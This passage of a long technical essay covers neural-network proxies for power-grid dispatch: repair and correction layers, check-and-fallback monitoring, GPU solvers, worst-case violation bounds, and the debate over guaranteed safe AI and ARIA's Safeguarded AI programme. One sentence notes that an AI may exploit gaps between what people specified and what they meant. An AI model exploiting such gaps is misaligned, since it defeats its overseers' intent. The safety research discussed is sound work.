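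The guarantee covers the plants' limits, the power balance and the reserves, but not the line limits. Chen and colleagues treat line limits as soft, so a dispatch may break them at a penalty of $1,500 per megawatt, as US market operators' dispatch formulations also allow. They leave extending the layers to line limits for future work.

When the town's load is 100 MW, the outputs of its two plants already add up to the load, so the balance layer has nothing to correct and the line stays overloaded by 2.45 MW. In training, the penalty would add $3,675 to the cost of this dispatch, which discourages the overload but doesn't rule it out.

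To keep the flow on the town's line at or below 70 MW, a repair replaces B with the larger of B and d − 70. At 100 MW of load, it adds the missing 2.45 MW. Here the repaired dispatch is also the cheapest at every load in the domain. But the repair would produce the same dispatch if the network always predicted zero for B, so the network contributes nothing. A good prediction matters more on a grid with loops and hundreds of plants, where there are many ways to relieve a line.

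Repair can also make a dispatch more expensive than necessary, because the balance layer divides the shortfall by headroom, regardless of price. In the example with 85 MW of demand, suppose the first plant costs $20 per megawatt-hour and the second $50. The repaired dispatch costs $2,780 an hour. Taking all of the missing 15 MW from the cheaper plant would reduce the total to $2,600, and the optimum, with that plant at its maximum, is $2,150.

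Chen and colleagues reduce this cost by training the network with the repair layers attached, so that it learns to make predictions that lead to cheap dispatches after repair. On a 13,659-bus grid, the resulting dispatches cost an average of 0.21% more than the optimum, including penalties for overloaded lines. An ordinary network with the same repair added only after training had an average gap of 20.59%. The largest average gap for their design in any test was 1.82%, on a 6,470-bus model of the French grid, which they describe as more congested than the others.

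### Completion and correction

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) presents a more general method that also applies to AC-OPF. The name stands for Deep Constraint Completion and Correction. The network predicts only some of the variables, and a completion step solves the equations for the rest. For AC-OPF, this step solves the power-flow equations with a numerical procedure such as Newton's method. If the procedure converges, power balances at every bus.

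Completion may leave a line, a plant or a voltage outside its limits. The correction step adds up the squared violations, computes how this total changes with the predicted variables, and moves those variables a little in the direction that reduces the total. It adjusts the other variables at the same time to keep the equations satisfied. The program repeats this step a fixed number of times, five in the AC-OPF tests.

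In the town, the network predicts B and completion sets A to d − B. At 100 MW of load, the violation v is 2.45 MW. The derivative of v² with respect to B is −2v, so a step of size γ raises B by 2γv and leaves a violation of (1 − 2γ)v. With γ = 0.1, each step removes a fifth of what remains:

| Correction steps | B | Overload left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.55 MW | 2.45 MW |
| 1 | 28.04 MW | 1.96 MW |
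| 5 | 29.20 MW | 0.80 MW |
| 10 | 29.74 MW | 0.26 MW |

The overload approaches zero but never reaches it. A larger step can remove the overload at once, but at γ = 0.6 it raises B by 0.49 MW more than necessary. On a grid with many limits, a large step may also violate another limit.

Donti and colleagues say the correction is guaranteed to converge when the constraints are linear, but only over an unlimited number of steps, so a program that stops after five can leave a violation. There is no proof of convergence for AC-OPF. Its equations are nonlinear, so the sum of squared violations can have a local minimum above zero, where the correction can get stuck. Donti and colleagues expect this to be rare because training should make the network's first guess nearly feasible.

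The DC3 paper reports tests on a 57-bus grid with 100 test cases. The largest violation in each case averaged 0.00 to two decimals. But in three cases, the dispatch cost less than the conventional solver's optimum, by 0.30%, 1.85% and 5.51%, which the paper attributes to slight violations. In the other 97 cases, DC3's dispatch cost 0.22% more than the optimum on average. The method therefore greatly reduces violations but guarantees only that the equations are satisfied, so an operator who needs every limit to hold still has to check its output.

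DC3 was about ten times faster than the solver PYPOWER in this test, but DC3 ran on a graphics processor (GPU) and PYPOWER ran on an ordinary processor (CPU). When both ran on CPUs, DC3 took 0.906 seconds and PYPOWER took 0.949.

### Check, then fall back

Control engineers have long used an arrangement that lets an untrusted component run a physical system safely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this "Simplex architecture". A high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified runs the system, and a backup controller takes over when a monitor detects an imminent violation. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

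On the grid, the proxy is the untrusted component and a conventional solver is the backup. The system checks the proxy's dispatch against every limit. If the dispatch passes, the system sends it to the plants, and if it fails, the solver computes a new one. No dispatch that breaks a limit in the model can reach the plants, however bad the proxy is. The check happens before the dispatch has any physical effect, which is an advantage over an aircraft, where the monitor has to act while there's still room to pull up.

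*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) says that a Simplex system is guaranteed to remain safe only if the backup and the module that decides when to switch both execute correctly. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, relax the first condition by checking the backup's output at run time too, so that nobody has to verify the backup in advance. This suits AC-OPF, where a solver may fail to converge. The operator then needs another fallback, because a check that rejects a bad dispatch can't produce a good one.

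Checking the cost of a dispatch is harder than checking its limits, because the optimal cost is unknown until a solver has found it. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* instead uses a second network to predict prices, and a simple formula turns those prices into a lower bound on the cost of any dispatch.

Suppose that in the town example, plant A costs $20 per megawatt-hour, plant B costs $50, and the load is 100 MW. The second network predicts a price of $48 for power in the town and $28 for room on the line. Power from A costs at least 48 − 28 = $20, and power from B at least $48. Any dispatch that meets the load therefore costs at least 48 × 100 − 28 × (A's output). Since A can't supply more than 70 MW, that is at least $2,840 an hour. If the first network proposes 69 MW from A and 31 MW from B, at $2,930, the dispatch is at most $90,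 or 3.2%, too expensive. The true optimum is $2,900, so the real excess is only 1.0%. An operator who allows 2% would call the solver unnecessarily in this case, but would never accept a dispatch that was more than 2% too expensive.

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* tests this on grids of 1,354 to 9,241 buses, with 240,000 load patterns each, the number needed to simulate one day hourly under 10,000 scenarios. On the largest grid, the combination of networks and solver was 925 times faster than the solver alone, while guaranteeing that no dispatch cost more than 1% above the optimum. As in the work of Chen and colleagues, the balance layer enforces the plants' limits, but the line limits are soft. The guarantee therefore applies to a cost that includes penalties for overloads, and a dispatch that meets it can still exceed line limits.

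The speedup depends heavily on how often the networks' answer passes. If the solver still does a fraction f of its former work, the whole system can be at most 1/f times as fast. When the guarantee on the largest grid tightened from 1% to 0.5%, the speedup fell from 925 to 64. On the smallest grid, it fell from about 1,780 to 1.9, because the networks were trained for a 1% target and very often missed the stricter one.

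In the town, a strict check on the line sends three quarters of evenly spread loads to the solver, so the system is at most a third faster than the solver alone. In the cold week, when the load stays above 90 MW, every load goes to the solver and the proxy only adds delay.

This matters because the fallback has to finish in time. Suppose there are 10,000 scenarios and the fallback takes three seconds to solve each one. One machine needs five minutes to solve the failures if 1% of scenarios fail the check, and an hour and 40 minutes if 20% fail. Failures are likely to come together, since a congested grid brings many scenarios close to a limit at once. An operator therefore has to size the fallback for the worst hour, which average speedups do little to predict.

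A related design always runs the solver but starts it from the network's dispatch, a "warm start", so the result has whatever guarantees the solver provides. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* cites speedups of 2 to 25 times from work on warm starts. Donti and colleagues tried a warm start with an ordinary network's output, but the output was too far from feasible to help.

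An operator who corrects or checks each output can also use a verifier. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for learned components in physical systems, recommends run-time enforcement alongside design-time assurance, particularly where complete verification is infeasible. For a proxy, a certified bound could show in advance that some limits will never trigger the fallback.

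### Whether fast solvers remove the need for a network

A faster fallback solver makes the arrangement safer, but it also weakens the reason for using a neural network. Until recently, most comparisons were between a proxy on a GPU and a solver on a CPU, because the sparse equations of a power grid were hard to solve efficiently on GPUs. New software can now solve them efficiently there.

Johnson, Lauinger and colleagues (2025), in *ExaModelsPower.jl*, compared GPU and CPU solvers for AC-OPF on 66 grids from PGLib, a public library of test cases. The CPU solver was Ipopt, which they rank among the fastest open-source options. Ipopt ran on a single thread. Two versions of the GPU solver MadNLP, "lifted" and "hybrid", differ in how they handle the equations inside each step. These are the results for the 12 largest problems, each with more than 75,000 variables:

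| Solver | Tolerance | Solved | Typical time | Typical largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipopt (CPU) | 10⁻⁴ | 12 of 12 | 33.3 s | 0.000005 |
| MadNLP lifted (GPU) | 10⁻⁴ | 12 of 12 | 3.4 s | 0.002 |
| MadNLP hybrid (GPU) | 10⁻⁴ | 12 of 12 | 4.5 s | 0.0000001 |
| Ipopt (CPU) | 10⁻⁸ | 12 of 12 | 37.2 s | 0.0000002 |
| MadNLP lifted (GPU) | 10⁻⁸ | 9 of 12 | 35.3 s | 0.0000001 |
| MadNLP hybrid (GPU) | 10⁻⁸ | 10 of 12 | 22.2 s | 0.0000002 |

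The times are a kind of geometric mean, with unsolved problems counted as 900 seconds, the time limit. At the looser tolerance, the lifted version is ten times faster than Ipopt, but it relaxes the equations slightly. If the violation of 0.002 per unit were in power, it would be about 0.2 MW on the usual base. The hybrid version is nearly as fast on these problems and much more accurate, but it solved only 23 of the 31 medium-sized problems, while Ipopt solved all 31. At the tighter tolerance, most of the GPU's speed advantage disappears. On small grids, the CPU was faster throughout.

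*GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with an average speedup of more than tenfold on large AC-OPF problems at medium precision and weaker results at high precision. *An Augmented Lagrangian Method on GPU for Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) extends GPU solvers to the stricter problem of finding solutions that also guard against equipment failures.

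Even 37 seconds is fast enough for a dispatch every five minutes, and a solver checks its own limits to a stated tolerance. Johnson and colleagues add that developers have mostly tested proxies on a few hand-picked grids, and that they know of none demonstrated on all of PGLib.

The most direct comparison of solvers with networks concerns power flow, the easier problem of finding voltages and flows when the dispatch is fixed. *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses* (Donnot, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) compares seven CPU solvers, two GPU solvers and three published networks on 15 grids. The team works at RTE, the French transmission operator, and one of the GPU solvers is their own. The fastest network beat the fastest CPU solver when that solver ran on one core, but lost when it used the whole processor, which was 16 times faster on average. The CPU solvers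 differed in speed by a factor of several hundred to a thousand, so how useful a network looks depends heavily on which of them it is compared with.

The solvers had an even larger advantage in accuracy. On a 118-bus grid, the average error in power balance was 0.0000011 per unit for a standard CPU solver and 0.0027 per unit for the most accurate network. Donnot and colleagues took the network's figure from its developers. However, the speed test used one network design on every grid without retraining or resizing it, so better-adapted networks might do better.

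These findings weaken the case for networks that replace power flow, but they help networks that propose a dispatch. The operator has to run a power flow to check an AC dispatch, and a fast, accurate solver makes that check quick. Some developers now put such a solver inside the proxy. *SABLE* (2026) presents a GPU power-flow solver that can serve as a layer in a network during training. Because computing exact gradients through a power-flow solver is slow, *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) proposes a layer for the same purpose that needs less computation. Such layers enforce the power-flow equations, but the resulting dispatch may still overload a line, as Chen and colleagues point out about an earlier method of this kind.

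Proxy developers have two replies to the faster solvers. One is that OPF takes more computation than power flow, so a neural network can save more time on it. Donnot and colleagues accept this. They cite GENCO, a 2026 neural solver whose developers report clear gains on OPF, and regard those results as compatible with their own.

The other reply is that some tasks require solving too many problems for conventional solvers to keep up. Chen and colleagues estimate that assessing a grid's risk in real time would require solving hundreds of thousands of economic dispatch problems within seconds. On their 30,000-bus grid, the proxy handled 256 dispatches in 11.7 milliseconds on a GPU, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 4.6 seconds for one on a single CPU thread. The proxy was about 100,000 times faster per dispatch, and the researchers say that matching its speed would require thousands of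 CPUs. GPU solvers for AC-OPF don't close this gap yet either. One GPU solving 100,000 large problems one after another, at 3.4 seconds each, would take nearly four days.

The choice of baseline affects these figures too. In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, the conventional solver starts without any line limits and adds only those that a trial dispatch breaks. On the 9,241-bus grid, this was about 250 times faster than the standard formulation, which includes every limit from the start. Against that slower formulation, the reported speedup of 925 would have been over 200,000. The stronger baseline makes the result more convincing, though it still used an open-source CPU solver with an idealised 24 processors, while the networks ran on a high-end GPU.

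That solver took 711 seconds for all 240,000 dispatches, and training the networks took 70 minutes, so the networks save time only from about the sixth such batch on the same grid. Chen and colleagues note that the set of running plants and the grid's layout typically change every hour. If each change required retraining, the solver would finish its batch long before the networks were ready. The saving therefore depends on the networks staying accurate when the grid changes.

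## The wider claim: the grid as a model for guaranteed safe AI, and the case against

Whether operators verify a proxy in advance or check every dispatch, they need equations that predict how a dispatch will affect the grid and a list of limits that the result has to meet. Some AI researchers want to build the same kind of safeguard for AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests can't justify enough confidence in a system that could do serious harm, because testers may miss a failure and conditions may change after the tests. They say that developers of systems above some level of risk should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety.

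### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The verifier may instead prove a bound on the probability of a violation.

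The town's proxy shows why the world model is necessary. Its output for plant B is dangerous only because it overloads the line from plant A. Without a world model, a verifier could prove that B's output never falls below zero, but nothing about the line.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The last column applies their definitions to a grid proxy:

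| Part | Lowest and highest level | For a grid proxy |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: assumptions are only implicit in the training data. 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world | Power flow equations that experts have checked, about level 3 |
| Specification | 0: none. 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts | Hand-written limits on plants, lines and voltages, level 3 |
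| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee. 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check | A MILP solver or α,β-CROWN, level 9 |

The grid scores highest on the verifier. Testing a proxy on random loads would be around level 3 on that scale, and Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8 for strong guarantees. They expect world models that engineers write by hand to reach level 4 or 5. But level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws, which means it never rules out anything that can happen. The DC equations fail this condition because they rule out losses. The specification is only at level 3, which is a major reason proofs about proxies are feasible.

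Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the guarantee include the risk that the world model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe relative to the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a grid with 288 dispatches a day and an ε of one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is 97% for a day but only about 0.003% for a year. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be below about one in ten million. The real risk may be much lower, since an error in the model need not cause an overload, but the formula counts every error as a failure.

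The framework brings together several older proposals. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry use a semi-autonomous car to show what makes AI hard to verify. Engineers can't be sure how many other road users the car will meet, let alone how they will behave. Tasks such as recognising objects are hard or even impossible to specify formally, and deep neural networks are large and take complex inputs. A proxy for OPF avoids most of these problems, because its inputs are a fixed list of loads and it doesn't have to recognise anything.

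According to Dalrymple and colleagues' summary, Seshia and his co-authors offer 15 principles for dealing with these difficulties. One is to replace a network with an abstraction that is easier to analyse. Another is to split a proof about the whole system into smaller proofs about its components. A third is to specify the behaviour of the whole system where nobody can specify a component. For example, engineers can write a formula for the distance a car must keep from other objects, even though no one can write one for what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image.

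Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) is more ambitious. Its main argument is that even an AI far more intelligent than people can't do what is provably impossible. They therefore want proofs at every level, starting with sensors and chips that provably meet their specifications and reveal any tampering. Computers would not run AI programs that lacked a safety proof, and DNA synthesizers would provably be unable to make certain pathogens. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest replacing neural networks with ordinary code that is easier to verify, which AI could write or extract from a trained network. For the town, that would mean discarding the proxy once someone works out the rule it approximates, B = max(0, d − 70).

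### The grid in ARIA's programme

Dalrymple was also the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed to demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow domain, where AI would have to outperform existing operations and be more robust. Balancing electricity grids comes first in its list of examples. ARIA's announcement of the programme, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), gave grids and clinical trials as its two examples.

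The thesis describes a "gatekeeper" that would work as follows. AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit both. Other AI models train a network for the task and search for a proof that it is safe. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the proof, and only then may anyone deploy the network. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because a wrong proof would fail the check. The statement to prove has the form

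for every starting condition C in the set I: P(unsafe trajectory | C) ≤ p

This combines a worst case over starting conditions with a probability over what happens next. It also covers a whole trajectory, the sequence of states that follows. The certified bounds on proxies cover every load in a domain, but each bound applies to a single dispatch.

The thesis lists the features that suit a domain to an early demonstration, and the grid has nearly all of them. Its problems range from three buses to tens of thousands, scientists understand the physics, better control would be worth a lot of money, and conventional solvers are available for comparison. The list also excludes domains that scientists don't understand well, where measurement is difficult, or where small initial differences lead to unpredictable outcomes. This is a sensible way to choose a first project, but it limits what a success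 would prove, because critics say the most worrying uses of AI are in the excluded domains.

One project in the programme, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, aims to give grid operators confidence in AI that coordinates small devices. *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that in the next decade Great Britain has to integrate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, which could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. Central dispatch of so many devices would take too much computation and communication. The alternative is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn by trial and error to act together. The industry hasn't adopted it because it comes without safety guarantees.

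A guarantee for such a system would be harder to prove than one for an OPF proxy. Suppose the town's load is 90 MW, and 2,000 cars start charging at 7 kW each when the price of power drops. Every charger stays within its own limits, but together they raise the load by 14 MW to 104 MW, which is outside the domain of every proof about the town's proxy. A useful guarantee would have to cover what the controllers do together and how their decisions affect the grid over time.

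In June 2025, Dalrymple made the case for proofs on the grid to a wider audience in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*. He starts with that April's blackout in Spain and Portugal and a substation fire that closed Heathrow airport for a day. He argues that AI could notice warning signs that operators miss and respond within milliseconds. It could also reduce the cost of keeping extra fossil-fuel plants ready, which operators do because they don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout. Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing.

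He thinks tests aren't a sufficient basis for handing control to AI, partly because fixing one failure may cause another. He therefore wants experts to write requirements, such as a minimum voltage, as equations, and AI to prove that its actions will satisfy them under all possible operating conditions. He adds that this guarantee holds only where the real situation is consistent with the mathematical model, so operators would have to monitor this continuously.

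One of his examples of what tests might miss is a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as clouds reduce the output of renewables. A proof could cover that combination even if nobody had thought of testing it, but only if the model includes the right variables. If the model treats the transformer's limit as the same in all weather, the proof doesn't cover overheating in a heatwave. Engineers therefore still have to foresee each thing that can vary, although this is much less work than foreseeing each dangerous combination.

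### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the selection of a team that was to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop would probably arrive soon without it. He had also come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

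ARIA decided to invest in the tools for modelling and proof instead, and to extend them from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He favoured this kind of application because AI might change society sooner than he had assumed, and because results come faster in information technology. He also wanted tools that would help people oversee AI systems as those systems took on longer research tasks.

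Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It says that £18 million was moved from machine learning to tools, and also gives a political reason for the change. The original thesis expressed hope for a worldwide scientific consensus that developers should use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

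Its applications begin with cybersecurity, which Ammann says is urgent because AI is getting better at attacking computer systems. Ammann also says there is evidence that verification works in this field. In an earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

In the new thesis, Ammann also writes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and proposes neural certificates instead. These are learned mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. Ammann says the same in that sentence about proofs for complex concurrent software, even though software security is the programme's new priority, so this is not a verdict on ARIA's grid work. The remark also concerns stability, which depends on how the grid behaves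 over time, whereas Venzke and colleagues proved limits on single dispatches.

Neither ARIA's interview nor the new thesis attributes the change to a failure on the grid. The thesis still lists energy dispatch among possible applications, and the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still gives grid balancing as an example. But the programme now puts cybersecurity first and is due to end in late 2027, so it is less certain to produce the grid demonstration Dalrymple proposed.

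### The case against

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that formal verification is useful, but they argue that it can't provide strong guarantees against the AI dangers people worry about most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) starts from the premise that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world.

Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the design of the landing computer was free of bugs for all legal inputs. The proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. He cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for around a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software verification would leave around four fifths of it.

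Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time directly studying what could go wrong and why.

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, which allows for everything that could really happen and possibly more. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

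The same approach would work for losses on the town's line. Suppose engineers know only that the line loses between 0 and 3% as much power as it delivers. They can ask for a bound that holds for every loss in that range. At a load of 100 MW, the proxy relies on plant A to deliver 72.45 MW to the town. At most 72.45 × 1.03 = 74.6 MW then enters the line, so the certified bound on the overload is 4.6 MW instead of 2.45 MW. If the engineers knew only that the loss was below 10%, the bound would be 9.7 MW. Both bounds are correct, but a bound becomes less useful as the engineers know less about the loss.

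Critics doubt that there is a useful middle ground in more complex settings. One comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be tight enough to be useful. Another asks how anyone would produce such an overapproximation for human psychology. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, where three extra springs modeled the soft rubber of the bat well enough. She acknowledges that this approximation has no certified error bound, so the example doesn't settle whether anyone can prove how far a simple model is from reality.

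Ammann also relies on run-time monitoring, with a Simplex-style backup for when observations differ from the model's predictions. The critic who dismissed overapproximations likes the monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and a monitor can check whether it still is. But the monitor can detect a deviation only after it has happened, so the backup has to be able to recover from that point.

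Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies to the objection about models. The first is that any method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is useful, but it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true. The second is that an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only in a predictable world, where people could build accurate models too. But the world might be predictable enough for such a plan and still too unpredictable for a safety proof, because the plan needs only one way to succeed, while the proof has to cover every way things could go wrong.

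Writing the specification is a separate problem. On the grid, the specification for a line is a limit in megawatts. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives a more general example: the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000. The logic is precise, but "harms" still needs a definition that a computer can evaluate. Some of the worked examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also leave out this step. The specification for a medical AI requires it to "precisely diagnose diseases", which describes the goal without giving a condition that a verifier can check.

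Dickson shows how much such a definition might involve. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting what a virus made from it would do in the human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Specifying that a chatbot never misinforms anyone would be even harder, since a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

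This argument is strongest against broad specifications. Proving that a DNA synthesizer will refuse to make anything on a list of known pathogens doesn't require a simulation of the body, because the list plays the same role as the limits on a grid. The proof wouldn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that broad specifications are difficult and that an AI may exploit any gap between what people wrote and what they meant. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do.

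The third main objection is size. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The proxies that Venzke and colleagues verified have 150 neurons. Hatfield-Dodds also points out that computers round the numbers they work with, so a proof about exact numbers applies to a slightly different system from the one that runs.

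However, Dalrymple and colleagues don't always require a proof about the network itself. They also accept a check of each output, like the check on each dispatch. This avoids the problem of the network's size, but checking an output still requires predicting its effects. A power-flow calculation is enough for a dispatch, but no comparable calculation exists for a chatbot's advice, so the world model and the specification are still difficult to produce.

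Both sides expect AI to make proofs easier to find. Dickson doubts that it will help as much with models and specifications, on which experts have spent decades. He thinks major help there would require AI more capable than human experts, which would arrive too late to prevent many of the dangers. Ammann expects useful help much sooner. The progress that led ARIA to change course supports her on the speed of AI development, but the measurements Dalrymple cited concern software research and development, so they don't show that AI can produce a trustworthy model of a cell or a society.

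Dickson's last objection is that a proof may be correct but describe a different machine from the one in use. A user can't tell whether an online chatbot is the one in the proof, and a physical device could have a hidden defect or a back door. Ammann's 2026 thesis treats this as an open problem and discusses possible solutions such as secure hardware and cryptographic proofs. A grid operator who runs the proxy can at least compare its weights with those in the proof, but the line ratings and reactances in the model may still differ from the real equipment's.

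### What each side should expect on the grid

Neither side makes detailed predictions about OPF proxies, but their arguments imply some. If guaranteed safe AI is a practical programme, verifiers should be able to bound a proxy's worst violations tightly enough for an operator to use the result. Better algorithms and training should keep these bounds useful as neural networks and grids grow, and the allowance for errors in the equations should be small enough to allow a cheap dispatch. Much of the work should also be reusable. Engineers verifying an AI controller for a water system, for example, would need new equations and limits but could keep most of the verification method.

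If the critics are right, proofs will succeed on small test grids, but on large ones they will give loose bounds or need too much computation. Realistic uncertainty about the equipment will make the bounds too wide to use. Any proofs that do work will depend on features specific to power flow, such as its ready-made limits or nearly linear equations, so the method will help little elsewhere.

Many results on the grid are compatible with both positions. The critics can accept a proof for a 57-bus proxy, because they already agree that verification works for small, well-defined systems. If the bound on a larger grid is loose, Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that a better verifier might tighten it. A more informative test would add the uncertainty in the equations to the certified bound for a grid of realistic size, and check whether the total fits within the operator's spare margin. In the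 town, a margin of 3 MW covers the original bound of 2.45 MW, but not the 4.6 MW that allows for line losses.

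## How far worst-case violations exceed average ones

The town's proxy overloads its line by 1.26 MW on average and by about twice that, 2.45 MW, at worst. On larger grids, the worst case is much further from the average. Venzke and colleagues measured the gap exactly for DC-OPF. Giraud and colleagues computed certified bounds for AC-OPF and trained networks to lower them.

### Exact worst cases for DC-OPF

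Venzke and colleagues tested seven grids with 9 to 300 buses. The table gives the largest violation of any generator's limits, in megawatts. The average column covers the test patterns, and the next column gives the maximum over all 100,000 load patterns, including those used for training. The worst case is the MILP solver's result for the whole domain. Each figure is averaged over five networks.

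| Buses | Loads | Average | Worst sample | Worst case | Worst case ÷ worst sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 5.2 |
| 57 | 42 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 5.6 |
| 118 | 99 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 6.7 |
| 162 | 113 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 6.9 |
| 300 | 199 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 7.7 |

On the 118-bus grid, the average violation is 0.2% of the maximum load of 4,242 MW, but the worst case is 24%. Running these networks on all 100,000 patterns would have revealed no violation above about 149 MW. The gap was proportionally larger for line overloads on the same grid, which reached 15.6 MW in the worst sample and 510.8 MW in the worst case. Across generators and lines on all seven grids, the worst case was on average 6.7 times the worst sample. The line result from the 118-bus grid raises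 that average considerably, and the average for generators alone is 5.0.

The ratio tends to rise with the number of loads, as we'd expect if the worst cases are near the corners of the domain. Suppose the worst case has every load at one end of its range, and a sample counts as close if every load is within a tenth of its range from that end. With three loads, one random sample in 1,000 is close, so 100,000 samples include about a hundred close ones. With 99 loads, the chance is one in 10⁹⁹. Venzke and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each load evenly over its range but doesn't make extreme combinations more common. The number of loads doesn't fully explain the ratio, since the 30-bus and 39-bus grids both have 21 loads and their ratios differ by more than a factor of two.

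The cost of a dispatch is a poor indicator of these failures. On the five smallest grids, the worst excess cost was between 1.6% and 3.8% of the cost of running the grid at full load. But on the 118-bus grid, a generator's predicted output could differ from its optimal output by 2.7 times the generator's operating range.

### Training against the worst case

Evidence is mixed on whether the usual penalty on violations at sampled loads lowers the worst case. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports that the penalty cut the worst-case generator violation by at least 25%. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, found that the penalty helped less on larger grids. With it, the worst case on the 118-bus grid fell only from 2,374 to 2,334 MW for DC-OPF and rose from 8,679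 to 9,069 MW for AC-OPF.

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis therefore added the worst case to the training loss. At each step, a MILP solver finds the load that causes the largest generator violation and records which neurons are active at that load. With those states fixed, the rest of the problem is linear, so the training program can compute how the violation depends on the weights and adjust them to reduce it. To save time, it uses the worst case to adjust only the weights between the last hidden layer and the output. In most of their tests, these weights had 8 to 10 times as much influence on the violation as the weights of any other layer.

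This reduced the worst case for DC-OPF by 24% to 79% on four grids. For AC-OPF on a 39-bus grid, the worst case fell from 42 MW to zero, so that network keeps every generator within its limits for any load in the domain. But on the 118-bus grid it was still 4,659 MW, which is more than the grid's maximum load. Training took one to two hours instead of three to five minutes. The average error on test data stayed the same or fell slightly in every case. *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees* (2023), a later paper by the same two researchers, reports substantial reductions from changing the training data during training.

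Giraud and colleagues replace the MILP with CROWN, the faster method that encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. CROWN's bound is a formula in the network's weights, so training can reduce it like any other loss. For a town proxy of the form B = max(0, w(d − h)), where h is the load at which plant B starts, the bound on the overload is 30 − w(100 − h) when the lower line has slope 1. If w = 0.95, the bound falls by 0.95 MW for each megawatt that training lowers h.

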